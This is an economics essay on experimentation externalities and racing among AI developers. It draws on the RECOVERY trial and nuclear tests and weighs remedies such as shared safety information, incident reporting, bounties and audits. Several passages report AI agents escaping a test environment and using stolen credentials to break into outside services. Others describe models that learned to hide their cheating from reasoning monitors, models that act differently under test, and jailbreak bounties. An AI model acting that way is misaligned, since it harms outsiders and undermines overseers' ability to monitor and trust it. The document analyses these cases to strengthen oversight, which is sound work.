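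Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors tried many existing drugs on their patients. A doctor who prescribes a drug to everybody learns little, because she can't tell who would have recovered without it. No company had a reason to pay for a proper trial of cheap drugs that were long out of patent.

The University of Oxford set up the RECOVERY trial in March 2020 with British public money. Any hospital in the National Health Service could take part, and about 175 did. Staff obtained consent and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which the researchers could determine largely from existing health records. They added and dropped drugs as results came in.

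| Treatment | Patients given it | Deaths within 28 days | Deaths with usual care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Tocilizumab | 2,022 | 31% | 35% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Azithromycin | 2,582 | 22% | 22% |
| Colchicine | 5,610 | 21% | 21% |

RECOVERY reported its dexamethasone result in June, about three months after the first patient joined. Among patients on ventilators, the drug cut the death rate from 41.4% to 29.3%, and doctors in many countries adopted it almost at once. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were prescribing, did not reduce deaths, which gave them good reason to stop.

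Dexamethasone cost a few pounds per patient. Because public money had paid for the trial, nobody gained exclusive rights and used them to raise the price, as a company had done with colchicine for gout. Few private trials of dexamethasone on this scale were expected, so crowding out private research was not a concern.

RECOVERY also solved the free-riding problem among hospitals by requiring little extra from each one, since most of the work was care they were already giving. Few other fields have anything like a single health service with patients, records and staff already in place, and many trials elsewhere that year were too small to produce conclusive results.

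### Who runs the tests, and on what

A public body can be incompetent. LOFT took some fifteen years and RECOVERY three months, so public ownership alone evidently doesn't determine speed. RECOVERY's organizers had a simple question and existing facilities, while LOFT's had to build a reactor, and the project's purpose changed along the way. A single laboratory also makes only one set of choices and can spend 12 firm-years on the wrong version of an idea, whereas five firms with different hunches may try five versions. Funding two laboratories would reduce this risk but duplicate some work.

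Capture is harder to fix. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so a bad test result was bad for its own programme. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some experts who worked for it testified that they doubted its emergency cooling rules. Congress then gave regulation to a separate agency. Consortia face similar pressure from their largest members, and the industry bodies and state testers that now examine AI systems might face it too. A tester is easier to trust when it commits in advance to publishing every result.

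Test conditions may also differ from real use. LOFT's first nuclear tests simulated the sudden break of a large pipe. In March 1979, three months after the first of these tests, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a valve that stuck open. The leak was small, and it confused the operators into cutting back the emergency cooling. The LOFT programme then turned to small leaks. RECOVERY's patients were all in hospital, and dexamethasone showed no benefit for those who did not need oxygen, so the trial gave no support for giving the drug to people at home.

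In the running example, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a good option would never succeed under the laboratory's conditions. Then even endless failed public trials only lower the odds that the option is good from 1:1 to 1:3, so the belief never falls below 1/4. The laboratory can't get the firms to the efficient stopping point of 1/12, however much it spends. It would do better to pay for trials in the firms' own plants, much as the RECOVERY trial took place in ordinary hospitals.

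## When more trials make things worse

Every remedy so far has aimed for more or faster trials, on the assumption that a failed trial hurts only the firm that ran it. But a reactor that melts down or a drug that poisons patients also hurts people who had no say in the trial, and it can turn the public against a whole industry. The risk a trial imposes on those who didn't choose to run it is a hazard externality. A firm that ignores this risk runs too many trials, the opposite of what happens when it ignores the information its trials give others.

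### Shared damage in the running example

Suppose each firm-year of trials does expected damage of *X* to each of the five firms, including the one that runs it. A firm close to giving up now compares a gain of 2*p* with a cost of 1 − 2*p* + *X*, so it stops when its belief *p* falls to (1 + *X*)/4. The planner counts the gain and the damage for all five firms, so it compares 10*p* with 1 − 2*p* + 5*X* and stops when *p* falls to (1 + 5*X*)/12. At *X* = 1 both stop at 1/2. When *X* is above 1, the firms keep running trials after the planner would have stopped.

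The corrective subsidy changes sign at the same point. Near the stopping belief, a firm-year of trials is worth 2*p* − *X* to each of the other four firms, so the right subsidy is 4(2*p* − *X*), which becomes a tax when 2*p* is less than *X*.

| Shared damage *X* | Belief at which a firm stops | Belief at which the planner stops | Right payment per firm-year at the planner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
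| 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | −0.67 |

If *X* is 2 and the firms start out 95% sure that the option is good, the planner would give up after 2.7 firm-years without a success. The firms would continue for at least 9.2. They may continue for longer, because the formula for a firm assumes that the others have already stopped. If the others are still running trials, a firm has another reason to continue, since its own failures make them all give up sooner. In this example, the firms can keep going until they are only 50% sure that the option is good.

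The calculation simplifies a lot by assuming that *X* is the same for good and bad options, that the damage ends with the first success, and that nobody learns from accidents. Real accidents would probably be more likely with a bad option, so firms could learn from them. The calculation also leaves out everyone except the five firms. If a firm-year does a further *Y* of damage to outsiders, the firms run too many trials whenever 2*X* + *Y* is more than 2. This can happen even if the firms themselves suffer no damage.

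### Contained tests and exposed ones

*X* depends on the trial as well as the technology. Engineers blew up BORAX-I at a remote site in Idaho, where the explosion threatened few people. For a contained test like that, *X* is close to zero, firms run too few such tests, and the earlier remedies apply unchanged. For a trial that exposes everyone, *X* may be far above 1. A payer who subsidizes all experimentation at a single rate will therefore set the wrong rate for at least one kind of trial, and firms will want to label exposed trials as contained ones.

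The limits of containment are hard to define in AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances. Testing an existing model privately adds little of either, but training a stronger one adds step hazard even if the company never releases it.

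### Releasing a system too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a model with two firms and two periods to show that competing AI developers can make both mistakes. Each firm has a system that may be unsafe. It can release the system in the first period, which reveals for certain whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. The test may miss a flaw but never finds a safe system unsafe. A safe system earns a firm with no competitor 1 per period. Releasing an unsafe one costs the firm *L* in liability and costs society *D*, which may be much larger, and the firm then withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

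Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, *L* is 1, and both periods count equally. The private test catches every flaw, so a firm learns nothing from early release that it couldn't learn safely. Suppose also that the first mover keeps 90% of the market, and that the two systems' flaws have a correlation of 0.5 because the firms use similar methods. The article's formulas then give the following expected profits.

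| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Firm releases early | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn 0.24 instead of the 0.29 they would earn if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the flaws were independent, a firm would wait if its rival waited and release early only if its rival did, so a race could start just because each firm feared the other would release early. Shared flaws make a race more likely because a head start is valuable only if both systems end up on the market, and two systems with shared flaws are more often both safe.

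Now suppose the two systems have identical flaws, each is unsafe with probability 60%, the private test misses one flaw in four, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. One firm's release then shows whether the other's system is safe. If its rival releases early, a firm earns 0.18 by waiting and 0.10 by releasing too. If its rival waits, the firm earns 0.07 by waiting and 0.02 by releasing. So both wait and earn 0.07 each, although each would earn 0.10 if both released.

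This is the same free-riding as in the earlier sections, but here it may be a good thing. If customers gain nothing beyond what they pay, society is better off with both firms waiting once *D* exceeds about 1.19, the point at which roughly a sixth of the harm falls on outsiders. A remedy for free-riding would then bring forward a release that should wait.

Choi and colleagues recommend liability equal to *D*/(1 + *C*), where *C* is customers' gain per unit of profit. This aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm can still gain by going first. To weaken that incentive, they suggest public support for open AI models, which would reduce the value of a head start, and more varied research, which would make shared flaws rarer. They think direct regulation of releases may be necessary because governments have little control over either.

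### Stopping only if the rival stops

Developers also decide how far to push their technology. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with such preferences might still not stop.

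In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both have stopped. When the risk is high enough compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm can stop first because it knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop as well.

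This reasoning is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, because the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. In one of the article's illustrative examples, the discount rate is 0.1 a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 25%. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so a race has about a 63% chance of ending in disaster within a year. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. If firms learn sooner, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would still rather stop second, so they take the technology somewhat too far.

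Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and news takes two years on average to arrive. By the article's formulas, if each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be willing to stop, both race forever in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, and the more the firms trust each other, the less likely two willing firms are to never stop. These thresholds are low only because racing is so dangerous in the example.

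Faster news doesn't always help. At a trust level of about 8%, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement fails because each firm prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival would respond so soon.

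### Slowing down without leaving the race

Firms that can slow down and speed up again have more options. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above that level. Two firms can pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as the safe level rises.

Suppose the safe level rises at half the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 2 a year, and its rival's lowers it by 1. Each firm's profit therefore grows by 1 a year if both race, and by 0.5 a year without danger if both keep pace with the safe level. Both prefer pacing if the hazard above the safe level is more than 0.5 a year. If the hazard is lower, Fudenberg and Koh show that no equilibrium in which firms respond only to current positions keeps them pacing forever.

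Firms may race even when both would prefer pacing. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up growth at a rate of 1 and avoids only the hazard, so it keeps racing if the hazard is below 1. A race that both would rather avoid is therefore possible when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, where the firms may end up either pacing or racing. Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the safe level rises at 90% of top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, which is an argument for faster safety research.

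Pacing is harder to sustain when companies use new models internally before releasing them, because a firm can race unseen for a while. With the discount rate of 3 a year and hazard of 0.75 used above, the article's formula implies that pacing holds only if rivals can see a new model within about three months. Pacing depends on the threat that both firms will race forever once one is caught cheating. This is a threat to experiment more, rather than to stop as in the five-firm game, but it has the same weakness, because the firms could call off the race if both gained by doing so.

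### The contest for leadership

In the running example, a firm doesn't care whether it or a rival makes the discovery, but AI developers care a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this rivalry from the hazard externality. The paper models three companies that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one company ruins all three, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

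| Rule | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The calibration is illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show that companies race, only what would have to drive them if they did and how much a common rule could then change.

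A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, while under a common rule a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Of the 0.083, impatience accounts for 0.0025, the hazard externality for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075. But the externality and the contest multiply each other's effects, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will chase the prize harder. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

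If only one company holds back, it achieves much less than a common rule would. When one of the three companies cuts its research to the coordinated 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

In Gan's model, adding a third company to a two-company race raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect when firms split a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed. The paper concludes that consolidation or cautious entry by a public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. Consolidation is awkward advice for a competition authority, and critics already warn that slowing AI development would protect the incumbents' profits.

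### Which way each remedy pushes

As shared damage rises, the case for prizes weakens faster than the case for subsidies. In the running example, the right prize is 40(1 − *X*)/(1 + 5*X*), which is 40 without shared damage, less than 6 when *X* is 0.5, and zero when *X* is 1. For the most dangerous AI research, commercial leadership is already a prize, and exclusive rights would enlarge it. A prize for finding a flaw in a contained test is different because it doesn't reward anyone for being more capable.

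A subsidy for computing power pays for dangerous trials along with safe ones. Paying for safety research is better, but racing companies offset part of the gain by speeding up. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies also raise their capability research to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord, the voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord's audits may reduce risk, but it lets each company go as fast as it likes.

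Taxing dangerous trials pushes in the right direction, though somebody has to estimate *X*. Nobody has run the trial that would reveal it.

Deadlines got the five firms working at full speed, which is the wrong effect when speed is the danger. A date after which everyone must stop would help if it came early enough, but firms would have the same reasons to extend it as before. In AI policy, a deadline can also mean a limit on how late a new capability may arrive, set so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. Gan's work on risk ceilings limits the delay to 12 months and caps the danger at about 1% a month. In his scenario, safety research must cut the final model's hazard to about 1/57 of its unprotected level, which takes at least 17 months even with all computing power devoted to it.

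Both promises can be kept if safety research is productive enough. A company could do safety research first and then follow its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts on that path a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for it, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity that makes this plan work, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

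Firms that can read their rivals' results run fewer trials themselves. This is a drawback of disclosure when the aim is more trials, but an advantage when the aim is fewer dangerous ones. Gan finds that if every company immediately published its capability findings, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, since no company could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its research. But the publication would have to be complete as well as immediate, and foreign rivals would read it too.

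Companies could instead reveal how capable their unreleased models are without revealing how they work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow internal research, which would shorten the time a company can race unseen.

Even this kind of openness could backfire, because a company that learns where its rivals stand may change how it divides resources between performance and safety. *Information Hazards in AI Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies this trade-off and how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects it. A laboratory experiment suggests that bad news about a rival can lead people to behave badly too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development,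 which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did players' attitudes to risk. Players seemed to respond to their rival instead. In the fullest regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often, though the evidence for that is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance. Each player's choices endangered only that player, so the experiment is evidence about the contest but not about the hazard externality.

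### Objections to the models

All these models assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree widely. If the five firms held different estimates of *X*, the firm with the lowest estimate would run trials the longest, and all five would share the damage.

The case for slowing down also depends on the risk being large. In the pacing model, two firms facing a low hazard are both better off racing, at least if outsiders bear none of the harm. Gan's model can't reproduce a race at half of computing power if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. He argues that his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a full-speed race. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the true figure is closer to 25% or 75%.

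Each model also leaves out something that could change its result. Choi and colleagues assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm but can't spend money on making systems safer. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can never restart, which makes them more reluctant to stop than they would be if they could pause. Gan's companies choose one research share and keep it throughout, and his common rule maximizes their joint value without counting what customers lose by waiting or what the public loses in a catastrophe.

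The assumption that matters most for free-riding is the pacing model's assumption that the safe level of capability rises by itself, at no cost to the firms. In practice, somebody has to run the tests that raise it. One developer's discovery about how to control a dangerous model is useful to all the others, including those that did no safety research, so developers who succeed in slowing down may still leave the safety work to one another.

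## Which remedies could work among AI developers

AI developers can free-ride on one another's safety work much as the five firms free-ride on one another's trials. Some of the remedies already exist in the industry, and events in 2026 have tested several of them.

A safety trial can be a contained test, in which staff or outside experts probe a model on isolated computers or try out a new way of monitoring it. A release is also a trial, because once millions of people use a model, everyone, including the developer's rivals, learns how it behaves.

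One success settles the question in the running example, whereas in AI safety, failures come closest to settling a question. A model that has passed a thousand tests may fail the next one, but if a model breaks out of its test environment, the safeguards were inadequate. Other developers can learn what to fix from a published failure of this kind, so it discourages useful trials less than the inconclusive failures that make the five firms give up.

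### How well the conditions hold

Most of the remedies assume that trials do more good than harm to everyone else, but trials can harm outsiders when containment fails. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, because they needed information for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during its own tests, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office (2026).

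Such escapes reduce the value of testing but don't eliminate it. Suppose the five firms' tests escape once in every 20 firm-years, and each escape does damage worth 10 to outsiders, or 0.50 per firm-year. A planner who counts this damage stops earlier, at a belief of 1/8 instead of 1/12. At that belief, a firm-year of trials is worth 1.00 to the other four firms. Subtracting the damage leaves a right subsidy of 0.50, compared with 0.67 if tests never escaped. The subsidy falls to zero only if an escape does damage worth 40 to outsiders, as much as a success is worth to the other four firms. Contained tests therefore still deserve encouragement, as long as escapes are rare and do limited damage.

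Rivals see a company's releases at once, but they can't see tests on its own computers, and even a serious failure can stay hidden. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September about researchers who believed the company had known by June that its agents had hijacked a German website. The letter asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed these incidents.

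Checking a result requires access to the model, and even that may not be enough, because a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

AI developers seem similar enough to learn from one another. Google and Anthropic both made a training mistake that taught models to hide their cheating. Models still differ between developers, so a safeguard that works on one needs testing on the others.

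### Sharing what firms already know

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's congressional testimony (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

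The agreement covers flaws in models, outsiders' attempts to attack or manipulate them, and dangerous abilities such as helping to build biological weapons. One common flaw is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the members shared or whether some contributed far more than others.

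Sharing of this kind should be fairly easy to sustain. Passing on a jailbreak that a company has already found takes little effort, and an accident at one developer could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Companies also share when they face a common opponent. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to exchange methods for detecting Chinese developers that copy their models' abilities, according to the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*.

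The Forum plans to try sharing with developers that are not members. In the running example, developers have less reason to join a consortium if outsiders get every result for free. But excluding outsiders from safety findings would be worse, because members also bear part of the damage if an outsider's model causes a disaster.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a proposal to sort the results of biological safety tests into three tiers by who should see them.

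AI developers can share results too, but sharing solves only part of the problem. It spreads what companies have already found without giving any of them a reason to search harder. The five firms see all of one another's results and still run too few trials. A harsher objection is that a private group that reports on itself gives governments an excuse not to pass binding rules. The Forum could weaken that objection by publishing how many flaws each member reported and how quickly the others fixed them. That would also show which members use others' findings without contributing their own.

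### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings in August. The companies switched off some of the usual external safeguards for the tests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

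In one exchange, AI companies tested each other's models without payment, since each got its own models tested in return. A rival has no reason to go easy on a model, and its tests may catch problems that the developer's own would miss. But the exchange covered only models that were already public, so it couldn't affect the decision to release them. An exchange before release would be more useful but harder to arrange, because each company would have to show a competitor its next product.

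In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of American antitrust law deters cooperation even where the fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024. The same year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on when competitors may work together. Felstead examines the risk that courts would treat joint safety work as an agreement to restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange sensitive business information. He considers two ways to create a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that specified conduct won't count as a violation. Congress could pass a law modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing, or regulators could issue guidance.

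Companies have shared information and tested one another's models without a new law, so antitrust law doesn't seem to have stopped them from doing either. It is a more serious obstacle to another arrangement on Felstead's list, an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Competitors who agree to hold back a product are restricting output, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

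A safe harbour for pauses could also protect collusion. Sovinsky's findings suggest that some companies have used research ventures as cover for collusion, and a pause agreed among market leaders could protect their lead from newcomers. A safe harbour should therefore cover tests, failures and safety methods, but not prices or release dates. A public authority that can weigh the interests of customers and outsiders should decide the pace of development. Joint testing could work among AI developers within these limits, but a joint pause would need public supervision.

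### Duties to report failures

Three governments have gone further and made some failure reports compulsory.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect for the largest developers | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time allowed for a report | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
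| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

Incident-reporting laws help the authorities more than they help other developers. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, incident reports usually go only from industry to a regulator, so a rival about to make the same mistake may not hear about it. California will publish anonymous summaries, but only once a year, which is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

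California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them.

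Companies that must report failures might look for them less closely, since they can't report what they haven't noticed. The EU partly guards against this by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models as well as report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protections to encourage responsible sharing. Legislators could, for instance, promise that a prompt report won't increase a company's fine.

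Compulsory reporting could work among AI developers with some changes. It should cover near misses and escapes as well as injuries, and the authority should send other developers an anonymous warning within days. Drug regulators face a harder choice because trial results can be inconclusive, whereas there is little doubt that a test failed if the model broke out of its test environment.

### A training error at Google

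Google's disclosure in October 2026 shows how useful a published failure can be to other developers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as passing a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the reasoning itself for such shortcuts.

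Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% while talk of cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to about 36.4%. If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

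The run was small and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run that did not expose the reasoning to the penalty, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Other developers can now learn this without repeating the mistake.

But information alone doesn't prevent such errors. Researchers from rival companies had already warned that some kinds of training might lead models to disguise their thinking. One of them, Bowen Baker of OpenAI, said the ability to monitor models' reasoning might be "extremely fragile", according to VentureBeat. Yet according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic repeatedly made a similar mistake. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's published case for its models' safety did not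 rely much on monitoring their reasoning, so protecting that ability was not a top priority. Redwood Research also warns that later models could partly inherit the habit of hiding their thoughts.

A public warning is most useful if it comes with a tool for acting on it. OpenAI researchers released most of the data and the code they use to measure whether a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Any developer can use these tests at almost no cost. But published tests can end up in training data, after which a good score means less, so OpenAI has a reason to keep some private.

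A sceptic would answer that Google chose what to reveal. It risked little by publishing an error from a small run, especially one that supported its policy of leaving reasoning alone, and outsiders can't know which errors it left out. The case therefore supports compulsory disclosure more than trust in voluntary disclosure. Disclosure carries over best to AI development as a fixed list of questions that every developer must answer at each major release. One question should be whether any training run penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

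### Bounties for model flaws

AI companies already pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a heavily guarded model without finding one. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour of searching, but people who earned nothing did most of the searching.

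Bounties suit jailbreaks because a company can check a report by trying the prompt. False reports are therefore less of a burden than they were for Google's open-source programme. Other flaws are much harder to confirm. For example, a company may need weeks of research to find out whether a model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

Company bounties also tend to keep findings within the company that offers them. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated its biology safeguards, and required participants to keep their findings confidential. Secrecy is sensible until the flaw is fixed, but the same jailbreak may work on a rival's model. The Forum could collect reports from every member's programme and share them with the other members once the first company had fixed its model. Members could also pay into a common fund that rewards jailbreaks that work on several models,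 since each would otherwise prefer to let another company pay.

Paying people to break safeguards also trains them to do it, and a company's bounty may be small compared with what a criminal or a foreign government would offer. Limiting access to vetted participants reduces this danger but leaves fewer people searching. If developers pool the reports, bounties also work among AI developers for jailbreaks and other flaws that a payer can check quickly. For hidden goals, paying for a researcher's time works better.

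### Government testers

The UK founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials want to understand the security risks of powerful models before those models reach the market.

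A government institute can run the same tests on every company's models and compare the results, which no developer can easily do. It can also use secret intelligence about weapons or attackers.

Public tests add little if companies respond by cutting their own. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to its internal ones, but it would presumably say so whether or not it was true. The institutes should avoid routine tests that a developer must run before selling a product. They can do more good by running long or unpromising studies, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and by working on safety methods that would help every company but give none an advantage.

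The institutes' independence is a bigger worry. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power while regulating it. The institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and a tester that publishes embarrassing results may get less access next time. The British institute's disclosure of the unsanctioned actions is encouraging, since the incident also reflected badly on its own test.

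Public testing can work for AI developers too, provided that the law guarantees testers access and the body running the tests has no mission to promote the industry. Opponents can reasonably argue that officials will lag behind the industry because companies pay far more for the same experts, but that is a better reason to raise salaries and borrow staff from universities than to leave the tests to companies.

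### Auditors and the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and relies on auditors whom the companies hire themselves. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described its principles as internal risk reviews, followed by outside auditors and evaluators, and then boards of directors who independently review the auditors' reports. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that federal legislation may follow.

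*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to have had an independent board committee review its compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants the controls to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", the kind of access that occurred in July.

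Many other remedies are weak because outsiders can't see how much safety work a company does, and audits could fix that. A government that wants to subsidize safety tests needs proof that they took place, and a developer that will hold back only if its rivals do needs proof that they are holding back.

The accord's audits don't yet provide this. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what the auditor finds, and the minimum standards are internal. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but are not among the accord's six companies.

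An auditor that wants a company to rehire it has a reason to avoid bad news, like the agent in Kuvalekar and Ravi's model who puts off looking for flaws because he would lose his job if he found one. AI companies could pay into a common fund that chooses the auditors, pays them a fixed fee and guarantees their contracts for several years whatever they find.

An auditor's access matters as much as who pays for the audit. In an exercise Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed.

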